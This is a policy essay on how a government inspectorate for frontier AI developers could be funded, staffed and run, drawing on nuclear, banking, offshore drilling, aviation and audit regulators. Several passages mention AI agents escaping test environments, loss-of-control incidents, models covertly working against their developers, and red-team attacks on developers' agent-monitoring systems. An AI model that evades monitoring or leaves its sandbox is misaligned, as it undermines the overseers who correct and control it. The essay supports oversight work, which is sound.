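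The bill to give CAISI a basis in law would authorise $20 million a year, which would just cover 130 people at the lowest salary and leave almost nothing for computing. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would pay for 130 people at $400,000 each and leave $48 million for everything else.

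Even the highest figure, $130 million, is small for the industry. It is what OpenAI paid about 87 average employees in stock in 2025, and a 0.13% levy on $100 billion of computing sales would raise the same amount.

The inspectorate doesn't need to pay everyone the same. The estimated 130 staff include 67 model evaluators, training engineers and information security specialists. If they earned $400,000 on average and the other 63 staff earned $150,000, salaries would total about $36 million a year. Lawyers and investigators might resent the difference, and some of the best would need more than $150,000, but this would save almost $16 million a year compared with paying everyone $400,000.

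Higher pay can also offset part of its cost by keeping staff longer. If a 25% pay rise doubled the average stay from three years to six, it would pay for itself, because the inspectorate would need a fifth fewer staff. It is uncertain whether 25% would be enough to keep people that long when the companies pay several times as much.

### How far mission can replace pay

Wills accepts that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, but argues that they can offer people the chance to serve the public and the authority to make important decisions. AISI's record supports his point about public service. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff at salaries well below what developers pay, with early access to models, freedom from commercial pressure and a direct route to the prime minister's office.

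The evidence on whether regulatory authority attracts specialists is weaker. AISI recruited quickly without regulatory powers, while the AI Office recruited slowly even though it had a law to enforce. But the AI Office's main enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so its 2027 recruitment will be a fairer test of whether specialists want the power to order a company to change a model.

Governments also compete with developers for idealistic staff. Anthropic's advertisement for its safeguards team asks for people who care about the effects of AI on society and want to reduce harm. Someone who wants to make AI safer can work on that at a developer for several times the pay, and may think she would have more influence there. An inspectorate has to persuade her that checking a company from outside achieves something the company's own safety team cannot.

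Thomas doubts that politicians will ever pay enough. He argues that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million, which is one of his reasons for preferring an SRO. He is probably right about $1 million, but an inspectorate may not need to pay that much. Congress has let bank regulators pay staff more than the ordinary scale since 1989, and it told the PCAOB to match private employers' pay. The PCAOB also fits Thomas's argument, because Congress made it a non-profit corporation whose staff are not civil servants, and its pay was still attacked.

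British experience suggests that limits on public pay can rise quickly. In *Britain badly needs a godfather of AI regulation*, O'Sullivan complained in 2023 that the Treasury was advertising for a head of cyber security at £57,000, half the national average for the job. She blamed rigid pay bands and public dislike of highly paid officials, but noted that more than 400 National Health Service managers earned over £150,000. AISI now offers up to £145,000, which did not require a change in the law.

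The Trump administration's preferred compromise is the "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for limited periods, and that this would require more money. A tour of two or three years suits an evaluator who brings current knowledge and works under a qualified inspector, but it is a poor fit for a lead inspector, who would leave soon after training, quite possibly for a developer.

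A founding law could settle most of this in a few clauses. It could let the inspectorate base pay for listed technical specialisms on developers' advertised salaries, excluding shares, and require it to publish how many staff it pays above the ordinary scale. An average of $300,000 to $400,000 for those specialists seems a sensible starting point. Most would still take a large pay cut, but a far smaller one than they would take to join the AI Office today. The law should also open technical posts to foreign citizens wherever clearance allows and provide for permanent contracts, since both would attract more candidates without raising salaries.

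## Organising inspections

An inspectorate with 18 people for each developer has to decide where they work, how often they inspect and what happens when they find a problem. Regulators in other industries visit at intervals, station inspectors at the site, or assign a team to one company and send the team information all year. An inspectorate for a frontier developer should probably combine these arrangements.

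### Visits, residents and dedicated teams

Periodic visits are the cheapest arrangement because a few inspectors can cover many firms. However, frontier developers change too quickly for periodic visits to suit them, and a company that knows the date can prepare. Short visits also leave inspectors little time to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted were less reliable than human researchers.

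The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It has usually assigned at least two residents to each site, each for no more than seven years, so the country's 54 sites need more than 100 of them. A resident walks through the plant, watches the control room, attends the operator's morning meeting and reads the staff's fault reports. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as fire protection. Residents can compare what managers tell them with what they saw that morning, and they are already on site when something breaks.

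This programme may shrink. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to revise its oversight of reactors to reduce "unnecessary burdens", with final rules due by November 2026. Anyone copying the NRC's numbers should therefore check its current inspection manual first.

Residents can also miss serious problems at their own plants. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had developed over several years while NRC residents worked at the plant.

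The Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks, the model for the earlier staffing estimate, spend most of their time reading. Banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their businesses and risks. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout, Hirtle and colleagues, 2015) describes how the teams also meet people throughout the bank, from directors to specialists, and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A few times a year they examine one subject in depth. Each team plans its work for the year and reviews it at the end.

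Bank supervisors disagree about where to base an inspection team. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has traditionally kept examiners in the offices of large American banks, while British regulators mostly work from their own.

### Continuous access matters more than a desk

Wills argues for supervision because nobody yet knows which detailed rules would make frontier AI safe. Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would begin with regular reports and use what they learned to spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, or stagger it so that hospitals or banks had time to prepare. The government would get early warning of risks without having to set rules that might soon be out of date.

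*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends starting with broad principles, overseeing closely how developers follow them, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. The argument assumes that a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate before the regulator can write good rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. A small company with one lawyer might not, which is a reason to limit supervision to the largest developers.

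The cost supports the same conclusion. Only nuclear power and finance have public officials who monitor individual firms this closely, and both have a small number of firms whose failure could be catastrophic. Frontier AI currently does too. Wills warns that a supervisor's remit may grow over time. If officials also had to deal with privacy and discrimination, the team of 18 would soon be too small for its original job.

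None of this requires inspectors to live next to the computers. Since they can read most of the evidence remotely, a permanent desk adds less than a steady flow of records and the right to ask about them. Some work still belongs on site:

- tests that need the model's weights, which should stay on the company's machines;
- private interviews with staff;
- meetings at which managers decide whether to train or release a model.

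An inspectorate can automate some of its monitoring. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, uses algorithms to search trading reports for signs of market manipulation, which it can do because the reports have a standard format. An inspectorate could monitor computing use in the same way, since a program can flag a training run larger than the company declared. But a program could not judge whether the company had a good reason to ignore a warning from its safety staff.

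A remote team has the clear disadvantage that it sees only what people write down, and managers who want to avoid a record can talk in person. An inspector based at the company might at least notice that the safety team had stopped attending launch meetings. A sensible compromise is for a few members of the team to spend a day or two each week at the company, with no one posted there permanently.

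### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These evaluators resemble resident inspectors in some ways, but they are private and the companies invite them.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a role close to an inspector's. Embedded evaluators would watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, speak directly to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's first partner for this work was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

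Anthropic supports pooled funding but pays Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, an evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture would probably fail the second condition, because in December 2025 it announced a large partnership to sell its clients services based on Anthropic's models.

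The agreement with METR is stronger. Since October, six METR employees have had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR, which takes no fees from developers, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, CNBC reports.

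Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluator METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in a few categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval before it publishes.

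#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each covers a defined piece of work:

- Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
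- Transluce will spend about six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can use some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But the terms vary, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI selects, although it may suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

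Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's research staff, so its work looks more like consulting than inspection.

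thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, the projects are short, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October have made a similar criticism. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and a longer project with Transluce may follow in early 2027. The projects look worthwhile as research, and no law required OpenAI to agree to them.

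#### Comparison with public inspectors

| Arrangement | Who employs the people | What they see | Who can act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC residents | The NRC | The plant, its meetings and its fault reports | The NRC |
| Federal Reserve teams | The Federal Reserve | Internal reports, meetings and staff | The Federal Reserve |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Most internal systems; no model designs or customer data | Anthropic |
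| Faculty at Anthropic | Accenture, which Anthropic pays | Details still unsettled | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Agreed models, data and staff | OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | METR | Records and versions of the model from one training run | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Selected models and tests | OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models | OpenAI |

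Anthropic compared its scheme with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The daily work may be similar, but a bank cannot end an examiner's access or decide what she may study, and the regulator can order the bank to change. METR cannot order changes, but it can publish its findings, most of which a bank supervisor would keep confidential.

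METR's published work shows what an inspectorate could gain from such people. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reported that both exercises revealed new weaknesses. An inspectorate could require every developer to undergo the same exercise in the same month and to fix any weaknesses found.

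The law should give inspectors at least as much access as a developer gives any outside evaluator. It should also let evaluators report a serious danger to the inspectorate without the developer's permission. Otherwise, inspectors could know less than the evaluators do.

### Whether inspections change behaviour

Nobody has run an experiment on AI developers, so good evidence on this question has to come from other industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) examined workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. It compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

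Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. They valued the avoided injuries at about $355,000 per inspection over five years, far more than an inspection costs.

Random selection makes this strong evidence. Inspectors normally visit places where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might show more injuries at inspected firms even if every inspection helped. But the study compared one inspection with none, so it does not show whether a second or tenth visit in the same year would help as much.

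*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) examined that question in an experiment on 960 industrial plants, run by the same team and with the same pollution regulator as the Gujarat audit experiment. Half the plants, chosen at random, received enough extra visits to roughly double their inspection rate. The extra visits went to randomly chosen plants within that group, so officials could not choose where to send them.

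The plants that received more inspections complied only slightly more often, and their average pollution did not clearly fall. The study attributes this partly to how the regulator normally chose which plants to inspect. When officials made that choice, they visited the plants they most suspected up to ten times a year, while half of all plants received less than one visit a year. The regulator also kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. The extra inspections, assigned at random, usually went to plants whose breaches, if any, were too small to bring a serious penalty.

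The researchers then used a mathematical model of the regulator's choices to estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the experimental result, but it supports Wills's view that officials need freedom to decide where to inspect.

The two studies are compatible. California's inspectors visited firms that might otherwise not have been inspected, and many of the hazards they found were probably cheap to fix. In Gujarat, pollution control was expensive, the regulator already inspected the worst plants, and an ordinary breach had few consequences. An AI inspectorate would be more like Gujarat's regulator, since its teams would already watch every large developer and safety measures can delay a valuable product. Doubling checks might therefore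 achieve little unless inspectors targeted them well and companies expected penalties for breaches.

### What a sample of training runs can reveal

Even a team that monitors a developer all year cannot examine everything. Suppose the company carried out 400 training runs in a year and 5 of them broke a rule, for example because staff gave a model internet access before testing it. The inspectors do not know which 5. If they pick *n* runs at random and check each one, the probability that they find at least one breach is:

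P = 1 − C(395, *n*) / C(400, *n*)

Here C(400, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* runs from all 400, and C(395, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* from the 395 that complied. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the sample misses every breach.

| Runs checked | Share of all runs | Chance of finding at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 41% |
| 80 | 20% | 67% |
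| 180 | 45% | 95% |

Even if there were five breaches, a sample of 40 runs would miss all of them 59% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that there are none. To be 95% sure of catching at least one, inspectors would have to check almost half the runs.

The first of the formula's two assumptions is that the inspectors have a complete list of runs. If the company left two of the five offending runs off the list, a sample of 180 would have an 84% chance of finding a breach, instead of 95%. If it left off all five, no sample would find any. Inspectors should therefore compare the list with records of chip use before they draw the sample, and should draw it themselves.

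The other assumption is that an inspector recognises a breach when she sees it. If she noticed only half of the breaches she examined, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 180 would fall to 72%. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had access to the plant but did not recognise the danger in time.

Inspectors can improve on random selection by focusing on the runs they suspect most. Suppose agents had internet access in 100 of the 400 runs, and 4 of the 5 breaches were among those 100. Checking 40 of the 100 at random would find at least one breach with probability 88%, more than twice the probability if inspectors picked 40 at random from all 400. But a company would soon learn which runs attract attention, and the inspectors' suspicions may be wrong. Checking 30 of the 100 and 10 of the other 300 would lower the probability to 77%, but any run could then be selected.

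### When supervisors know and do not act

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* seven weeks later. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

The bank's assets had tripled from $71 billion to $211 billion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. As it grew, it moved to a different group of supervisors, who needed time to build a team. In late 2021 they issued six findings about the bank's liquidity, its ability to raise cash when depositors want their money, yet still rated it satisfactory. In August 2022 they lowered the bank's governance rating and began to prepare an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems. They still had not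 finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

The bank's exposure to rising interest rates got even less attention. Examiners noticed weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 without issuing a formal finding. They planned one in November 2022 but had not sent it when the bank failed. According to the review, some staff felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting, and a policy of reducing the burden on banks had made supervisors less assertive.

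The review blamed the bank's managers first, and faster supervision might not have saved the bank. Michael Barr, who led the review as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took office only in July 2022, and much of his criticism concerned decisions made before then. But the dates, which do not depend on his interpretation, show that supervisors had over a year to make the bank repair its liquidity planning.

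An earlier report described some of the habits that cause such delays. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that staff often knew of problems but were afraid to contradict their superiors. Managers wanted agreement before they acted, and each round of discussion weakened the original concern. Examiners also deferred too much to the banks. Beim relied on interviews, so he could not measure how often this happened, but the examiners at Washington Mutual seem to have faced similar problems.

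### Deadlines and escalation

In these cases, doing nothing was easiest for a supervisor, because anyone who wanted to act had to gather more evidence and persuade colleagues, while nobody had to justify a delay. An inspectorate can reverse this by making the next step automatic unless a senior official stops it and records why.

The NRC has used a version of this method since 2000. It classifies inspection findings as green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of importance to safety. A published table sets out how these findings lead to more inspection and, eventually, to an order to shut down, so a plant's managers can see in advance what would happen after another white finding.

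An AI inspectorate could use a simpler scale. The deadlines here are illustrative:

| Finding | Example | Time to repair | If the company misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Agents can leave a test environment | Temporary fix in 24 hours, full repair in 14 days | Immediate restriction on the use of agents |
| Serious | Monitoring misses a known kind of misbehaviour | 30 days | Daily fines, then a restriction after another 30 days |
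| Ordinary | Test records are incomplete | 90 days | The finding becomes serious |

The inspectorate needs deadlines too. It should send a finding to the company within ten working days of having enough evidence, because the company cannot fix a fault that inspectors are still discussing among themselves. If a developer has more than five serious findings open at once, the inspectorate's director should meet the developer's board and decide whether to restrict its work. Silicon Valley Bank accumulated 31 open supervisory findings, and this rule would have drawn attention to it much earlier.

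Inspectors should close a finding only after testing the repair, because a plan or a promise to hire someone does not stop an AI agent from escaping. Any team member should also be able to send the director a written disagreement without their manager editing it, which would address part of the problem Beim described.

Automatic penalties could tempt inspectors to grade a serious fault as ordinary to avoid a dispute. To discourage this, staff from another team could regrade a sample of findings each year. A company will sometimes have good reason to need more time, since a hasty change to a monitoring system can create new gaps. The director could then extend the deadline once, in writing, and require a temporary safeguard until the repair is complete.

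### One year at one developer

If each of the 18 people in a company team has 200 working days a year after holidays and illness, the team has 3,600 days a year to spend on its developer.

| When | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| All year | Routine monitoring | 1,800 |
| February to April | Horizontal examination | 450 |
| June | Unannounced check | 200 |
| September and October | Follow-up | 350 |
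| As needed | Incidents and major new models | 500 |
| December | Annual assessment, training and the next year's plan | 300 |
| Total | | 3,600 |

**Routine monitoring.** Each week the company sends inspectors a report on its training runs, computing use, new internal uses of models, and safety incidents. Inspectors check the figures against one another and ask about any inconsistencies. They meet the company's safety staff every fortnight and its board twice a year. They also attend the meetings that decide whether to begin a very large training run or give staff a new model.

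A **horizontal examination** asks several companies the same question at once. In the first year, the question could be how quickly each developer notices that an agent has left its test environment, since OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach. Inspectors would stage the same harmless escape at all five developers and time how long each took to notice. If four noticed within an hour and the fifth took nine days, the fifth would struggle to argue that faster detection was impossible. The shared evaluators would design the test so that every team ran it the same way.

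One morning in June, inspectors begin an unannounced check by asking for the complete list of training runs from the past twelve months and the matching chip records. Reconciling the two takes about 60 days of work. The inspectors then choose 80 runs and spend one day examining each. They spend the remaining 60 days interviewing the people who carried out those runs.

Of the same 400 runs, the team might choose 60 of the 100 in which agents had internet access and 20 of the other 300. If four of the five breaches were in the first group, inspectors would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If their suspicions were wrong and all five were in the second group, the chance would be only 29%. The next year, inspectors should therefore look more closely at runs they had considered safe. They should also vary the month of the inspection so that the company can't predict when to prepare.

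**Follow-up.** In the autumn, inspectors return to every serious finding from the horizontal examination and the June check. They run a slightly different version of the test the company failed, in case engineers repaired only the exact fault they had been shown. For urgent findings, inspectors test the repairs as soon as they are due rather than waiting until autumn.

The 500 days in reserve may not be enough. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. At 20 days each, 80 incidents would take a team 1,600 days. The team would have to investigate the worst ones itself, check only a sample of the company's reports on the others, and borrow staff from teams whose developers were having a quieter year. It should cancel the unannounced check only as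 a last resort, because a company in that much trouble has the most reason to leave something off the list.

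## Keeping inspectors independent of the firms

A team that spends 3,600 working days a year on one developer will get to know its engineers well. Some inspectors will have worked with those engineers before, and some will hope to join them later. Regulators of offshore drilling, aviation and company audit have all had trouble with ties like these, though the ties influenced them differently in each case.

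### Gifts and job offers in the Gulf of Mexico

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and inspected their platforms. The agency brought in $13 billion a year, or 95% of the department's revenue, according to a case study by the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021). On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in American history.

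President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate the disaster. The commission blamed the companies for the immediate causes, but also found that demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had often led the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), to put development ahead of safety. MMS had tried under several administrations to make companies adopt documented safety management systems. The industry objected, and the rule came only in September 2010, after the disaster. Jeff Ruch, who ran a group that works with government whistleblowers, told KPBS (2010) that the message passed down to staff was "Move the leases".

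Inspectors at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a lot of freedom and little support. About 60 of them covered nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Mary Kendall, the Interior Department's acting inspector general, told Congress that they had little direction on what to inspect or how, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps*.

Kendall's office had already investigated one MMS district, Lake Charles in Louisiana. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) describes inspectors who accepted meals, hunting trips and entry to shooting contests from the companies they inspected. Two of them flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane with a manager from an offshore production company. One of the two later wrote in an email that he took gifts only from "good friends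 that I wouldn't write up anyway".

Ethics training did little to stop this. Every Gulf region employee received it each year, yet only one person reported any gifts or paid travel between 2005 and 2009. Staff told investigators that the gifts mostly ended after MMS dismissed a regional supervisor, Don Howard, in January 2007. Howard had taken trips and other gifts worth about $6,700 from a drilling contractor, then improperly signed a letter supporting the contractor's $90 million insurance claim.

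Job offers were a separate problem. One inspector had come to MMS from Island Operating Company, which ran platforms for their owners, and within three months he was inspecting its platforms. In 47 inspections up to May 2008 he recorded 16 violations. In June he began discussing a job with the company and suggested a salary of $65,000. He then inspected four more of its platforms, found no violations, and left to join the company in August. Federal prosecutors declined to take the case.

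These figures are weak evidence that the inspector was lenient, because at his earlier rate four inspections would have turned up no violations about a quarter of the time by chance. The stronger objection to his inspecting a prospective employer is that nobody can now tell whether he was lenient. He should have obtained a written waiver first, and a supervisor who knew about the job talks could have sent someone else.

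Kendall's greatest concern was how easily people moved between the agency and the industry. Many of the inspectors and company staff had known each other since childhood. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the district manager told investigators. The investigation did not link these ties to the Deepwater Horizon explosion, so its findings are better evidence about the agency's culture than about the cause of the explosion.

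The Interior Department split MMS into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. MMS also promised a two-year waiting period to reduce conflicts of interest. *A New Horizon* (2010), a later review by the department's Office of Inspector General, recommended rules for all dealings with companies. The national commission thought the split did not fully protect safety work from pressure to increase production. It asked for an independent safety agency within the department, which Congress did not create.

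The separation lasted, but the government later weakened some of the stricter rules. About ten years after the spill, the safety bureau's director was Scott Angelle, a former Louisiana oil and gas regulator. E&E News' *‘Broken’ Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill* reports that he led the weakening of rules on blowout preventers, which are meant to seal a well in an emergency. He was carrying out the president's policy of reducing burdens on energy companies, and no reorganisation of the inspectorate could have prevented that.

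### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to make checks on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people belonged to the unit that did this work, and fewer than 50 FAA officials oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers.

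The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA gradually handed most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. According to a timeline the Transportation Department's inspector general published in 2020, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile given the flight-control software MCAS more power over the aircraft and extended it to low-speed flight, and important FAA officials did not know about these changes.

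*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about a troubling simulator test in 2012, but nobody told the FAA. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the aircraft's software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure when representing the FAA, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

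Delegation was only one of the causes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and a regulator with more staff might also have believed them. But an official who had reviewed the design herself would have been harder to mislead.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and to assign officials to advise them. Congress also banned managers from interfering with these employees' work. The reform has partly succeeded, as a group of experts reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against these employees. In January 2024 a fuselage panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board partly blamed weak FAA oversight of the factory. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue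 the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and it gave some of this work back in September 2025.

An AI inspectorate will also depend on the developer's staff. For example, OpenAI's own employees search its logs for incidents, and no public body could easily replace them. The inspectorate should therefore approve the people who do this work by name, let them report to it directly, and require the company to justify any dismissal. It should also repeat some of their searches. Approval has to lapse when the product changes, as the case of Boeing's MCAS flight-control software shows, and developers change models far more often than Boeing changes aircraft.

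### The leaked inspection lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of each large audit firm's work every year. It doesn't tell the firm which audits it has chosen until shortly before the inspection, because a firm that knew earlier could tidy those files and neglect the rest.

KPMG had done badly in these inspections and wanted to improve. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped to inspect it, and he brought confidential documents with him, including the list of audits due for inspection that year. According to prosecutors, a KPMG partner told Sweet that he was most valuable then and would soon be less so. A second PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG a few months later. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada stayed at the PCAOB and supplied the lists for the next two years while seeking a job at KPMG.

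KPMG staff reviewed the selected audits again before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in February 2017, when a partner who had learned that her audit was on the list reported the scheme, and KPMG told the PCAOB. KPMG dismissed several senior people and in 2019 paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC, which also found that some KPMG auditors had cheated on training tests.

The PCAOB tightened its controls on confidential information. No second leak of this kind has become public, but this is only weak reassurance, because the first continued for about two years and came to light only when someone at KPMG reported it. The legal basis for prosecuting such leaks has also weakened. Prosecutors had treated the lists as stolen property and won convictions, but in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws.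 An AI inspectorate's founding law should make leaking an inspection plan, or using a leaked one, an offence in itself.

The inspectorate can also keep fewer secrets. If inspectors draw a random sample of training runs on the morning of an unannounced check, nobody can leak the sample beforehand. The date and the questions for a horizontal examination still need protection, so only the people preparing them should know them.

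### What research shows about the revolving door

Economists have looked for two effects in regulators who hope to work in industry. These regulators might treat a future employer gently, or they might do their jobs unusually well to show what they know.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online CVs to trace the careers of tens of thousands of American bank regulators. More regulators left for industry when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The researchers favour the explanation that complex rules make regulators' knowledge more valuable to banks. But the study measured job moves rather than individual regulatory decisions, so it could miss favours that particular examiners did for particular banks. It also found that regulators' stays became shorter over time,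 especially among the better educated.

The SEC's lawyers provide a closer test because researchers can see how their cases ended. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal followed 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages recovered relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher than those who did not, although there were signs of leniency in a subset of cases. With a long hiring ban, the SEC might therefore have lost some of its most effective lawyers.

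In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched decisions at the US patent office with examiners' later jobs. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other likely employers. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. Later inventors cited the extra patents less often, which suggests the leniency let weaker inventions through.

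The difference probably comes from how visible the work is. An SEC lawyer argues in open court against the kind of firm that might hire her, so being tough helps her job prospects. A patent examiner decides largely alone, and outsiders rarely review a patent she grants. An AI inspector who grades a confidential finding is more like the patent examiner. The inspector's work could become more like the lawyer's if several people decided each grade and the inspectorate later published its main findings.

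Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry during their last year in office.

Inspectors can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to the prospect of industry jobs. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a schedule fixed in advance. Because both inspected the same banks, differences between banks could not explain the results. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Where state regulators were more lenient, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid. The study found no sign that the prospect of industry jobs explained the gap. State regulators seemed to give more weight to the local economy. Inspectors in a country or state that is proud of its AI companies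 could become lenient in the same way, even if none of them ever changed jobs.

### How influence works in AI policy

Nobody has yet tested for these effects among AI inspectors, because there are hardly any. The closest evidence comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Experts described the main channels of influence in these numbers of interviews:

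| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as steering debate towards some risks and away from others | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They disagreed about the revolving door. Some did not see a major problem yet, while others expected problems once governments began to enforce rules. One expert compared the field to nuclear power in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

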